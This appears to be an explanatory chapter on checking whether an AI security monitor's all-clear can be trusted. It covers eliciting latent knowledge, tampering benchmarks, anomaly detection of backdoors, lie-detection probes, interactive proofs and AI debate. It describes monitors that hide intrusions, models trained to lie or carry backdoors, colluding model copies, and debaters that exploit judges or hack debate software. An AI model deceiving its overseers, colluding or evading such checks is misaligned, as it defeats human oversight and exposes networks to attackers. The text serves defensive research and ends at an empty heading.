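The detectors in Canale's complete system found 127 of 209 simulated attacks. Fixed rules sent 102 of these to human analysts whatever the language model concluded. The model could therefore have hidden at most 25, even if incompetence, a hidden fault or loyalty to the attacker had led it to close every alert the rules allowed.

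The other 82 attacks never reached the model, so it could not detect them. Many more would escape if the attacker used new methods, since Canale's detectors did much worse on unfamiliar attack types. Fixed rules protect well against a bad monitor but are weakest against an inventive attacker, which is the main reason to have a strong model read the records as well.

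## Telling a true measurement from a faked one

A strong monitor may detect signs of an intrusion that no analyst would notice. Those signs are useful only if the monitor reports them, and analysts who can't see them can't easily check whether it has. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the general form of this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group.

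### The diamond in the vault

Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't follow most of what the machinery does. The AI chooses its actions like this:

1. A search program proposes a sequence of actions.
2. A prediction model takes that sequence and the camera's footage so far, and predicts what the camera will show next.
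3. Another model, trained on human judgements, rates how good the predicted footage looks.
4. The system carries out the sequence with the highest rating.

A sequence that leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal, or interferes with the camera, can get as high a rating as one that stops the thief, because the owner would see the same picture.

The prediction model, however, has to treat these cases differently, because it can't reliably predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a theft unless something in its calculations reflects the fake or the interference. In this sense the model has information that the diamond is gone, which Christiano and colleagues call latent knowledge. They ask how to train a model to report it. They agree that many independent sensors would help, but they don't want safety to depend on people installing more and more of them to keep up with the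 AI.

### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious approach is to add a second output, called the reporter, to the prediction model. The reporter answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and can draw on everything the prediction model has computed. Developers train it on scenes that people can judge with confidence, for example because a weak AI was running the vault and any tampering was easy to see.

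Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- **The direct translator** takes what the prediction model has worked out about the room and puts it into human terms.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer.

People judge the training scenes correctly, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. They differ only when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is still there. If the human labels contain mistakes, training favours the simulator because it copies them.

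Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a version of this. They call an answer honest if it is the one that the model itself considers most probable. If $Y$ is the thing in question, $o$ is what the model observes and the probabilities are the model's own, then the answer $y$ is honest when

$$\Pr(Y = y \mid o) \geq \Pr(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible answer } \hat{y}$$

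Friedl and colleagues proved that training which judges a model only by its behaviour may produce the simulator if the people or programs grading the answers make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the graders make mistakes during training that follow a pattern the model can learn, every model that earns the best possible score in all circumstances is a simulator.

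The first result rules out certainty, but it gives no probability, so it doesn't show that simulators are common. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings, the approach most later research has tried.

### From the vault to the network

In intrusion detection, the diamond in its place corresponds to a network without an intruder, and the camera corresponds to the telemetry. A monitor that works like the human simulator gives an all-clear whenever a competent analyst reading the same logs would have found nothing. It can do this without colluding with the attacker, because it has learned to match the analysts who labelled its training data. It therefore makes no use of anything it can detect that they can't.

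Unlike an intruder's AI, the AI in the vault belongs to the owner, who can question it, retrain it and examine its internal calculations. The defender may never see the intruder's model, and can therefore use the methods in this section to examine the monitor but not the attacker. This limits how far the comparison applies.

The vault's prediction model also receives the list of actions, including any that interfere with the camera. A monitor receives only telemetry. If an intruder has falsified that telemetry perfectly, the monitor has no latent knowledge of the intrusion to report. Eliciting latent knowledge helps only when the intruder has left traces too faint or complicated for people to detect.

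The software that measures the monitor's internal activity also belongs to the trusted computing base, because an intruder who controls the monitor's machine can fake those measurements too.

### More labels, or none

Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to get better training data. In one, a person runs the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result knowing what really happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong. A reporter that imitates an observer who checks for every trick people know would get them right, but it would still fail on a trick nobody knows.

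A second proposal has AI assistants teach people much more about the world. This raises the limit but doesn't remove it, because training may give a model knowledge more efficiently than anyone can explain it to a human. A third proposal has people adopt the model's description of the world, but that description may contain nothing they would recognise as a diamond.

Security teams already use the first of these methods when they stage break-ins. The testers know where they went, so the labels are right even if the analysts saw nothing. But a monitor that caught all 3,000 staged attacks might have learned to spot intrusions, or only what a skilled tester would look for. In the second case, it would miss an attack that the testers don't understand, which is the kind to expect from a more capable AI.

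This reasoning is about worst cases. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would produce. A defender would like to know how often training would produce the bad one, but can't learn that from a worst-case argument.

If human labels encourage imitation, another option is to train without them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) did this on a task where models outperform people. Its method reached 80% accuracy, as good as training on the correct answers, while people managed about 60%. The method failed on a task where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, which was designed to be impossible because models don't connect mentioning the sun with quality.

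Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual test data make such methods look better than they are. In those datasets, truth is the most prominent feature, the training examples are balanced, and every question has a definite answer. When they built datasets that lacked these properties, no method worked reliably, including methods that train on easy cases and are then applied to hard ones. Telemetry probably lacks all three properties, because intrusions are rare, many events are ambiguous, and a model may represent what an analyst would conclude as prominently as what happened.

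### The first benchmarks

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested the vault problem experimentally in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Measurement tampering means making the measurements look good without making the thing measured good. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer that the detector never sees in training. In a trusted set of simple examples, the measurements always match the truth. In a larger untrusted set, all the measurements are sometimes positive when the truth is negative, and the detector has to tell these fakes from genuine positives.

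| Dataset | Measurements | What the detector has to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Three outputs of a short program | Whether the program left the diamond in the vault | Several methods clearly beat simple baselines |
| Stories | Three checks by an auditor | Whether an AI in the story really made its profit target | Best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Three features of a rewritten text | Whether the original text met a condition | Best method somewhat better than the baselines |
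| Function correctness | Five to ten test cases | Whether a program is correct | No method beat the simplest baselines |

Most of the methods use a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a model calculates internally while processing an input. For the best one, Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognise botched tampering, where the measurements contradicted one another, then used it on examples whose measurements all agreed. Another probe learned to tell trusted examples from untrusted ones, on the theory that fakes look stranger than genuine cases. A third method retrained the model while leaving doubtful examples out of part of the training.

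On the diamond data, these three methods had AUROC scores of 0.93, 0.91 and 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen genuine case gets a better rating than a randomly chosen fake, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper describes these results in one passage as close to those of a probe trained on the true answers, and in another as well short of them.

A detector with a score of 0.93 would be useful but would raise many false alarms. If the ratings of genuine and fake cases follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 95% of the fakes would also flag about a third of the genuine cases. In the earlier example in which half of the intruders can dictate the report, 105 of 19,509 all-clears were wrong. If the detector did as well there as on these short programs, it would flag about 100 of the wrong all-clears and 6,400 of the right ones. The chance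 of an intrusion behind an unflagged all-clear would fall from 0.54% to about 0.04%, but only about one in 65 investigations of flagged all-clears would find an intruder.

The best method assumes that tampering sometimes fails and leaves contradictions. The methods did poorly on the text properties and function correctness datasets, which contain no strong evidence of this kind. A more capable intruder would presumably make fewer mistakes. Roger and colleagues also used fixed examples, so no attacker in their experiment was trying to evade the detectors.

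### Whether the picture has its normal cause

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed a different test in 2022. Normally, the vault's model predicts a picture of a diamond because light will reflect off a diamond. If a robber swaps in a perfect fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but has a different cause. A detector could learn how the model normally arrives at its prediction and flag any case where it arrives there differently, without having to learn what tampering looks like.

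The difficulty is defining exactly what an "explanation" of a model's output is and then finding one. The Alignment Research Center had no adequate definition at the time and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would be impossible. Experiments have used statistical substitutes.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced the standard test. Its models answer questions correctly if the prompt mentions Alice and follow a faulty rule if it mentions Bob. The detector sees only easy Alice questions. It records a list of numbers $x$ from inside the model for each question, and learns their average $\mu$ and how they vary together, $\Sigma$. It then scores each new question by its distance from the average, measured against the normal variation:

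$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^T\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (x-\mu)}$$

A large distance suggests that the model is working in an unusual way. The *mad research update* from EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, reported an average AUROC of 0.95 with a simple detector of this type.

Part of that success probably came from the names. Every normal question contained the name "Alice" and every abnormal one "Bob", so a detector could do well just by noticing an unfamiliar name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used 16 names of each kind and tested the detectors on names they hadn't seen. They also took the trusted questions from the easiest quarter and the test questions from the hardest.

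Most scores fell, some by a lot. Detectors on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B averaged between 0.89 and 0.97 on arithmetic but only 0.42 to 0.53 on the other subjects, about as good as guessing. In some of those subjects the model had barely learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. But the detectors also failed on questions about city populations and the sentiment of texts, where the model had learned to do so. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* calls the results on Llama discouraging. Those results were worse than the ones on Mistral 7B, a less capable model, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

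Running several of these detectors together doesn't solve the problem. Johnston and colleagues found that the scores of different detectors based on internal activity had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 across tasks, so the detectors would mostly fail on the same cases. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that more elaborate methods, which trace how parts of the model affect its answer, did not consistently beat looking at the activity alone.

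*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer method that does much better on planted faults. The method creates many slightly altered versions of a model and measures how much each alteration changes performance on trusted examples and how much it weakens the model's original answer to a new input. If the two effects rise and fall together, the same internal machinery probably produces the answers to both the trusted examples and the new input. Otherwise, the new answer is suspect. On language models with several kinds of backdoor, the method scored at least 0.98, even on models modified to defeat detectors of internal activity.

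This method partly answers the worry that no test can find a well-hidden backdoor. The defender only has to recognise the fault when an attacker triggers it, which the Alignment Research Center expected to be far easier than finding the secret signal in advance.

The method assumes that a hidden fault uses parts of the model that normal work doesn't depend on. Lyons Keenan and colleagues reasonably argue that a fault that interfered with normal work would show up in ordinary tests. But the assumption doesn't apply to a monitor that overlooks an intruder through its normal reasoning, because nothing unusual has happened inside the model.

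The defender also needs a set of trusted examples and access to the model's internal numbers, which most rented models don't provide. For an intrusion monitor, the trusted examples would be records from days when the network was certainly clean. Spies typically went undetected for months in Mandiant's cases, so logs from a period that seemed quiet are a risky choice. Records from an isolated test network would be safer but less like those from the real network.

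### Whether the monitor believes its own report

A defender might instead test directly whether the monitor is lying. Researchers usually define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), whether lying has a consistent internal signature for a probe to find is an open empirical question.

Even testing a lie detector is hard, because a model trained to claim that the sky is green may still believe otherwise, may have come to believe the claim, or may just have learned the words. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, examined seven families of models that researchers had used in such tests and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

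The three, who work at AISI, therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning states a belief that their answers deny. One model "knows" that the user is a woman. Asked to translate a sentence into French, it uses the feminine forms, but when the user asks, it denies knowing the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues tried four detectors:

- a probe that reads the model's activity while it answers
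- a probe that reads its activity when it replies to "did you lie?"
- a classifier that uses its answers to 50 unrelated questions
- another AI that reads its written reasoning

Cooney and colleagues scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. When a prompt told models to lie, the first three detectors had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On models trained to lie, their medians fell to 0.52, 0.65 and 0.50. The AI that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, but the test favoured it, because the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief.

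All four detectors worked better on prompted lies when the model was more capable, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. This is encouraging for a defender with a strong monitor, but nobody knows whether it holds for lies that come from training.

A pass from a detector with a score of 0.65 may add little confidence to an all-clear. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest reports, which at that score means it catches 31% of lies. If 1% of all-clears are lies, a flag would raise the chance that an all-clear is a lie to about 24%, which is well worth investigating, but a pass would lower it only to 0.7%.

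Cooney and colleagues also reran an earlier probe that had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate. After they corrected an error in how its threshold was set, it caught 73.2%. They conclude that lie detectors may be useful as one tool among several but can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Giving an all-clear requires that kind of claim.

They point out a further limit of their experiment. To build a test, researchers must first show that a model believes something other than what it says, which is already a kind of lie detection. The tests therefore contain only lies that some method can expose, and a more capable model's lies may not be among them. Also, none of the 13 models had been under pressure to get past the detectors. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses less artificial examples, Chinese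 models censored by their developers. All three models it tested had honesty scores below 30%, so they provide many falsehoods that no researcher planted.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) is more optimistic, concluding that probes detect sabotage effectively and can catch deception that a model never puts into words. One reason it gives for saying that a model believes something is that the model could not otherwise have done so well on its training text. That is reasonable for well-known facts, but it doesn't apply to a current intrusion, which a monitor can't have learned about in training.

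A probe may also respond to something other than lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes tracked whether the model was following instructions, or how likely its answer was, rather than whether the answer was true. This would be a serious fault in a probe used to check all-clears. "No intrusion found" is the most likely answer on almost any day, so a probe that tracked likelihood would tend to pass it whether or not it was true.

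Probes can completely miss a hostile model that believes its hostility is justified. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), one probe detected 100% of cases from a model that concealed its hostility but none from an equally hostile model that believed its own justifications. A monitor that convinces itself that suspicious logs have a harmless explanation might also pass a probe, because it would believe the all-clear it sends.

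## Whether a weaker checker can verify a stronger reporter

Probes and lie detectors come with no guarantee, because nobody knows how often a new kind of lie would get past them. But a weak checker can test some claims made by a dishonest and far more powerful party without examining that party, and can calculate beforehand the greatest possible chance of being fooled.

### Checking a product without computing it

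A simple example comes from multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with $n$ rows and $n$ columns by the schoolbook method takes $n^3$ multiplications. Suppose a powerful computer claims that $C$ is the product of $A$ and $B$, and the checker doesn't trust it. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published this test:

1. After receiving $C$, the checker tosses a coin $n$ times to make a random list $r$ of zeros and ones.
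2. It multiplies $B$ by $r$, which gives a list of $n$ numbers, and then multiplies $A$ by that list.
3. It multiplies $C$ by $r$.
4. It accepts $C$ if the two results are the same, that is, if $A(Br) = Cr$.

A correct $C$ always passes. Take the tables

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

where the last number in $C$ should be 50. With $r = (1, 0)$, both sides give $(19, 43)$ and the error escapes. With $r = (0, 1)$, the left side gives $(22, 50)$ and the right side $(22, 51)$, so the checker rejects $C$. Of the four possible lists, two expose the error.

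No wrong answer can do better than that. Let $D = AB - C$, so that $C$ passes only if $Dr$ is all zeros. If $C$ is wrong, $D$ has a non-zero entry somewhere, say $D_{ij}$. Imagine that the checker has tossed every coin except the one for $r_j$. Changing $r_j$ from 0 to 1 changes the $i$th number in $Dr$ by $D_{ij}$, so at most one of the two values can make that number zero. A wrong $C$ therefore passes one round with probability at most one half, and 20 rounds with probability at most

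$$2^{-20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

Each round takes about $3n^2$ multiplications. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, computing the product takes a trillion multiplications, while 20 rounds of checking take six billion, about 167 times fewer. Faster ways to multiply exist, but the fastest listed in *Randomness in Computing* (Raskhodnikova, 2022) takes time proportional to about $n^{2.373}$, so checking is still faster for large tables.

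The limit of one in a million holds no matter how intelligent the other party is. Repeating the test helps, unlike repeating an all-clear, because the checker makes a fresh random choice each time. But the other party must not know $r$ in advance, or it could construct a wrong $C$ that passes. The checker therefore needs its own source of random numbers that the attacker cannot access.

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, so a small trusted computer could use such tests to check that a large untrusted one really ran the intended monitor. The model would have to use exact arithmetic, since rounding makes results differ slightly even when no one has tampered with them. A pass would show that the monitor computed the all-clear from its input, but the monitor could still be mistaken.

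### Interactive proofs

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) proposed a general theory of such checks. A powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier asks questions to test it. Completeness means that an honest prover almost always convinces the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false claim with only a small, known probability, whatever the prover does. If that probability is $s$ for one run, the probability that a false claim passes all of $k$ independent runs is at most $s^k$.

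The theory's best-known result is Adi Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, which builds on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems that have an interactive proof with an efficient verifier, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with similarly limited memory, however long that takes. One such problem is deciding whether the first player would win a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both sides played perfectly. An ordinary computer could check the answer by questioning a prover powerful enough to work it out.

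Shamir's method turns a claim into one about a long sum of the form

$$H = \sum_{x_1 \in \{0,1\}} \cdots \sum_{x_n \in \{0,1\}} g(x_1, \ldots, x_n)$$

where $g$ is a polynomial and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime $p$. With $n = 20$, the sum has about a million terms. The verifier can check it without adding them up:

1. The prover sends a polynomial $g_1(x_1)$, which is supposed to be the sum over all the other variables.
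2. The verifier checks that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = H$.
3. The verifier picks a random number $r_1$, and the prover now has to justify the value $g_1(r_1)$ in the same way, with one variable fewer.
4. After $n$ rounds only $g(r_1, \ldots, r_n)$ is left, and the verifier computes this one value itself.

If $H$ is false, the prover has to send a false polynomial to get through step 2. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so each random number gives the prover at most a $d/p$ chance of getting back to a true claim. Over all $n$ rounds, the chance of fooling the verifier is at most $nd/p$. For 20 variables, degree 3 and a prime near $2^{61}$, that is less than one in $10^{16}$.

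Engineers have used these ideas to build systems that let a company check whether an untrusted cloud provider ran a particular program on a particular file. The company keeps only a short summary of the file. In many of these systems, soundness also depends on the prover being unable to break some cryptography, so a version that uses only hash functions would be safer after this year's findings. Producing the proof usually takes far more computation than running the program.

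### What makes an all-clear different

The checker in Freivalds' test has $A$ and $B$, which determine whether $C$ is their product. Someone checking an all-clear has no exact definition of an intrusion and has only telemetry that the attacker may have supplied.

An all-clear is hard to verify because "nobody has broken in" is a claim about everything that happened on the network, including events that no sensor recorded. The difficulty doesn't come from its being a negative statement. An interactive proof can establish that no entry in a log matches a given signature, because the log is finite and a match has an exact definition.

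Theorists represent outside information as an oracle, a black box that a computer can consult but not look inside. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) use an oracle to represent human judgement and observations from a camera or sensor. They point out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that consult an oracle.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that if a result depends on every answer from the oracle being right, the verifier has to check every answer and saves no work. An all-clear is such a result, because one hostile event makes it false. Suppose a monitor reports that all one million of a day's records at Axelsson's hypothetical site are harmless, when 20 of them come from intruders. A person who can reliably judge any single record would need to check a random sample of about 139,000 to have a 95%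 chance of including at least one of the 20.

Chen and colleagues constructed proofs with a single prover for "robust" computations, whose output stays the same if a small share $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong. The number of answers to check grows roughly in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. If every intrusion affected at least 10% of the records, a random sample of 29 would include a sign of it with 95% probability. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy to make computations robust, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This would help with unreliable analysts, but it wouldn't make an intruder leave traces in more of the records.

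### What no virus detector can do

Even a checker with true data and an exact definition may face a question that no program can always answer. In the 1980s Fred Cohen proved this for computer viruses, which he defined as programs that can alter other programs to include a copy of themselves, possibly a changed copy. The proof in Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, is short:

1. Suppose there is a perfect detector, $D$, which examines any program and correctly decides whether it is a virus.
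2. Consider a program that runs $D$ on itself and infects other programs only if $D$ classifies it as harmless.
3. If $D$ classifies it as a virus, it infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If $D$ classifies it as harmless, it infects other programs, so it is a virus.
4. $D$ is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector can't exist.

Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* reaches the same conclusion from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer this correctly for every program. Evans takes an arbitrary program, prevents it from altering files, and adds a final instruction that infects a file. The result is a virus exactly when the original program finishes, so a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem.

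Rice's theorem, from 1953, is more general. It shows that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide for all programs whether they have it. A better definition of malicious behaviour therefore wouldn't remove this limit. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review several such results in malware analysis, including one about programs whose harmful behaviour appears only after a trigger.

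These theorems rule out only a detector that is right about every possible program. A detector that is right about nearly all the programs people actually run would still be extremely useful. Cohen pointed out that for any particular virus there is a detector that can recognise it, though some virus can evade each detector. Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem is solvable for them in principle, but even 16 kilobytes of memory has $2^{131{,}072}$ possible states.

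A detector can also make only one kind of error. Evans gives the extreme example of a detector that calls every program a virus and so never misses one. A more useful version lets the computer run only programs on an approved list. If the list contains no viruses, no virus runs, but neither does any harmless program that nobody has approved yet.

Another possibility is to restrict what programs can do, so that nobody has to predict what they will do. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, identified three kinds of system that could be protected in this way:

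- systems whose users share nothing
- systems that limit both sharing and how far shared information can travel
- systems that can't run data as a program

He thought that only the second was of practical interest to most of society, and that complete isolation was the only policy anyone could yet prove safe. A mail system that can only display messages is an example of the third kind. A collector that only stores and displays records received over a one-way link comes close. Giving those records to a language model weakens this protection, because the model may follow instructions the attacker has written into them.

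A perfect virus detector wouldn't give a perfect all-clear anyway. An intruder with a stolen password may run nothing except the organisation's own software.

### Claims precise enough to prove

Cohen also showed that no program can always decide whether two programs behave the same way. But any computer can tell whether two files are identical. So a defender can verify that a machine loaded exactly the approved code, even though no general method can verify that unknown code is harmless. People can sometimes prove much more about a particular program, especially if they write the program and its proof together, as with seL4.

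A weak checker can verify several other claims that matter for security:

| Claim | How to verify it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| This machine loaded exactly this software | Compare signed fingerprints with a list | Flaws in the software, and any takeover since it started |
| These log entries are the same as at the checkpoint | Recompute the hashes | Whether the entries were true |
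| This program found no match in this log | Check an interactive proof, or run the program again | Attacks that the program can't recognise |
| One program can't alter another's memory | Run a proof checker | Faults in the hardware or in the proof's assumptions |

Together, these claims reduce the number of ways to fake an all-clear, but they don't imply that nobody has broken in. If the first three hold, an attacker still has to take over running software, get false entries recorded before the checkpoint, or use an attack that the detection program doesn't recognise.

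### Adding an opponent

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way for people to judge answers too complicated for them to check directly. Two AIs each give an answer and then take turns making short statements, after which a human decides which one made the most useful true statement. The debate is zero-sum. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

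An opponent could make checking an all-clear much easier. A lone checker would have to sample 139,000 records at Axelsson's site, but an opponent has to point out only one. For example, a monitor reports a quiet night, and its opponent points to a login to the backup server at 3 a.m. The monitor replies that this was scheduled maintenance. The opponent then shows that somebody created the maintenance request at 4 a.m. The judge can settle the dispute by comparing the two times, without reading the rest of the log.

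Irving and colleagues proved that an efficient judge can decide any problem in PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. In one of their examples, a debater claims to know how many prime numbers there are up to some huge limit and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too. The opponent picks that half, the debater splits it again, and this continues until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. The same procedure would work for counting failed logins in a log. With 1,048,576 entries, 20 rounds of halving would leave one entry for the judge to read.

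"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture, while two debaters saw the whole picture and chose which pixels to reveal. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% with pixels from a debate. Its accuracy with debate pixels was 74.4% when the lying debater didn't have to commit to a wrong digit in advance.

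An ordinary all-clear is more like what researchers call consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and a weaker judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, many of the errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. The paper's own protocol applies soundness to a conversation by accepting a claim only based on checks that each have a limited chance of passing something false.

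### Flaws that neither debater can find

The 2018 theorem assumes that debaters can find any flaw, however much computing it takes. Real AIs can't, and this leads to the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. Suppose a monitor defends its all-clear with an argument of 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The opponent may be sure the conclusion is wrong, but a step it challenges at random has only a 1% chance of being the false one. To the judge, the argument looks like an honest one with 100 true steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that such arguments emerged naturally in earlier experiments.

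Doubly-efficient debate, introduced in 2023, avoids the problem by requiring one debater to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. The other debater checks every step and points out an error, and the human judges only a small, fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. The honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computing even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

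Debate works well for checking an all-clear if a person could recognise every sign of an intrusion by reading carefully enough. The monitor would write a verdict on each of a million records, the opponent would check them all, and the human would look at one disputed record. But many signs of a skilled intruder may be recognisable only to a model, and in that case no complete argument for the all-clear can be made in steps a person can check.

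Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, doesn't need the entire argument. It works like this:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues in the same way on that smaller claim, until it reaches one that a human can judge.

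If an argument contains a flaw that neither side can find, the estimator can assign low probabilities to many of its claims. The prover then has to show that a particular probability is wrong, which it can't reliably do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using computation comparable to the prover's.

An honest prover also needs a stable argument, which is one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. If it can't find one, it loses even when it is right. The protocol therefore errs towards false alarms. "Every one of these million records is harmless" is an unstable argument, since a tiny doubt about each record adds up to a large doubt about the whole. The monitor would have to support its all-clear with several lines of evidence that don't all have to be perfect.

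The first version of this paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way the paper defined stability. Three of its authors found and corrected the error. Human readers can also miss mistakes in a safety proof, so it makes sense to have a computer check such proofs, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras did for one of their main theorems in 2023.

### How fragile an argument can be

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol that handles the same class of problems. One debater, Alice, splits her claim into smaller ones. The other, Bob, then either picks one of them to debate further or shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts, in which case she loses.

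In their example, a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If Alice says that two thirds of them do and the claim is actually false, at least a sixth of the papers must be ones she is lying about. Bob can pick a paper at random from those she relies on and will catch a lie with probability

$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}$$

But if she says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one bad paper is enough to overturn her argument, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets him reject an argument like that.

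In the first case, Bob's chance is one in 4, so the measure of sensitivity, $\rho$, which is the inverse of that chance, is 4. With $d$ levels of smaller claims, his chance is at least $\rho^{-d}$. For three levels that is one in 64, so about 190 random tries would give him a 95% chance of finding a lie, whereas the full tree contains 970,299 claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only as a black box can succeed with substantially fewer tries.

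For the claim that a million records are all harmless, $\rho$ is a million. A computer can easily check a million records. But if each verdict depended on a hundred fragile details, and each of those on a hundred more, the opponent would have to make ten billion checks. An opponent that can recognise the bad record doesn't need to search at random, but these theorems don't guarantee that it can.

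The new protocol has two further advantages for security. Its guarantee holds for every question, while the 2025 guarantee holds only on average over many questions, which gives little assurance when an attacker chooses the question. The new protocol also makes honesty each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. In the 2025 protocol, the estimator's winning strategy may depend in a complicated way on which dishonest prover it faces.

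### What a debate about an intrusion would need

The judge has to be good enough to follow the argument. A security team with tens of thousands of alerts a day would like to use a cheap AI model as the judge, but an October paper gives a discouraging result in its title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). It also describes an experiment in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but taught the debaters to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging, but it notes that many experiments gave the debaters evidence that the judge lacked, and that tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and logic found smaller gains.

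The debaters' incentives have to stay opposed. Irving and colleagues designed debate mainly as a way to train AIs, after which the debates could stop. A defender would need to keep holding them, because an intruder might take over a debater long after training. One honest debater of comparable skill is enough to expose a false all-clear, so an attacker couldn't win by taking over only the monitor, but could by taking over both debaters or the software that carries their statements to the judge. Irving and colleagues warn that a strong AI might hack the debate's software so that both sides win.

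If the attacker, the monitor and the opponent are copies of one model, they could collude without a break-in, so a defender can't assume that the opponent will want to expose the attacker. Chen and colleagues consider the most worrying assumption in debate to be that one debater is truthful, so they looked for proofs with a single prover. Even if both debaters say only true things, they could collude by never mentioning the intrusion.

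The debaters should also be about equally strong, since a much stronger one could tell lies that the other can't refute. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both, but two copies of a model will tend to overlook the same intrusion. Using two models of similar strength from different developers would be a reasonable compromise, although strong models share many mistakes even when their developers differ. A defender can get some of the benefit of debate without a formal guarantee, as Tsegai and colleagues did when they had one agent argue against each triage decision.

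Finally, the debaters need true evidence to show the judge. In the digits experiment they couldn't lie about the pixels, and Irving and colleagues state that "debate only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie". A tamper-evident log partly meets this condition, because a debater can reveal one entry with a short proof that it is in the log. But if the intruder made the machine record false entries, two honest debaters could agree on a false all-clear, and the judge would have no dispute to settle.

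## A real case: the OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

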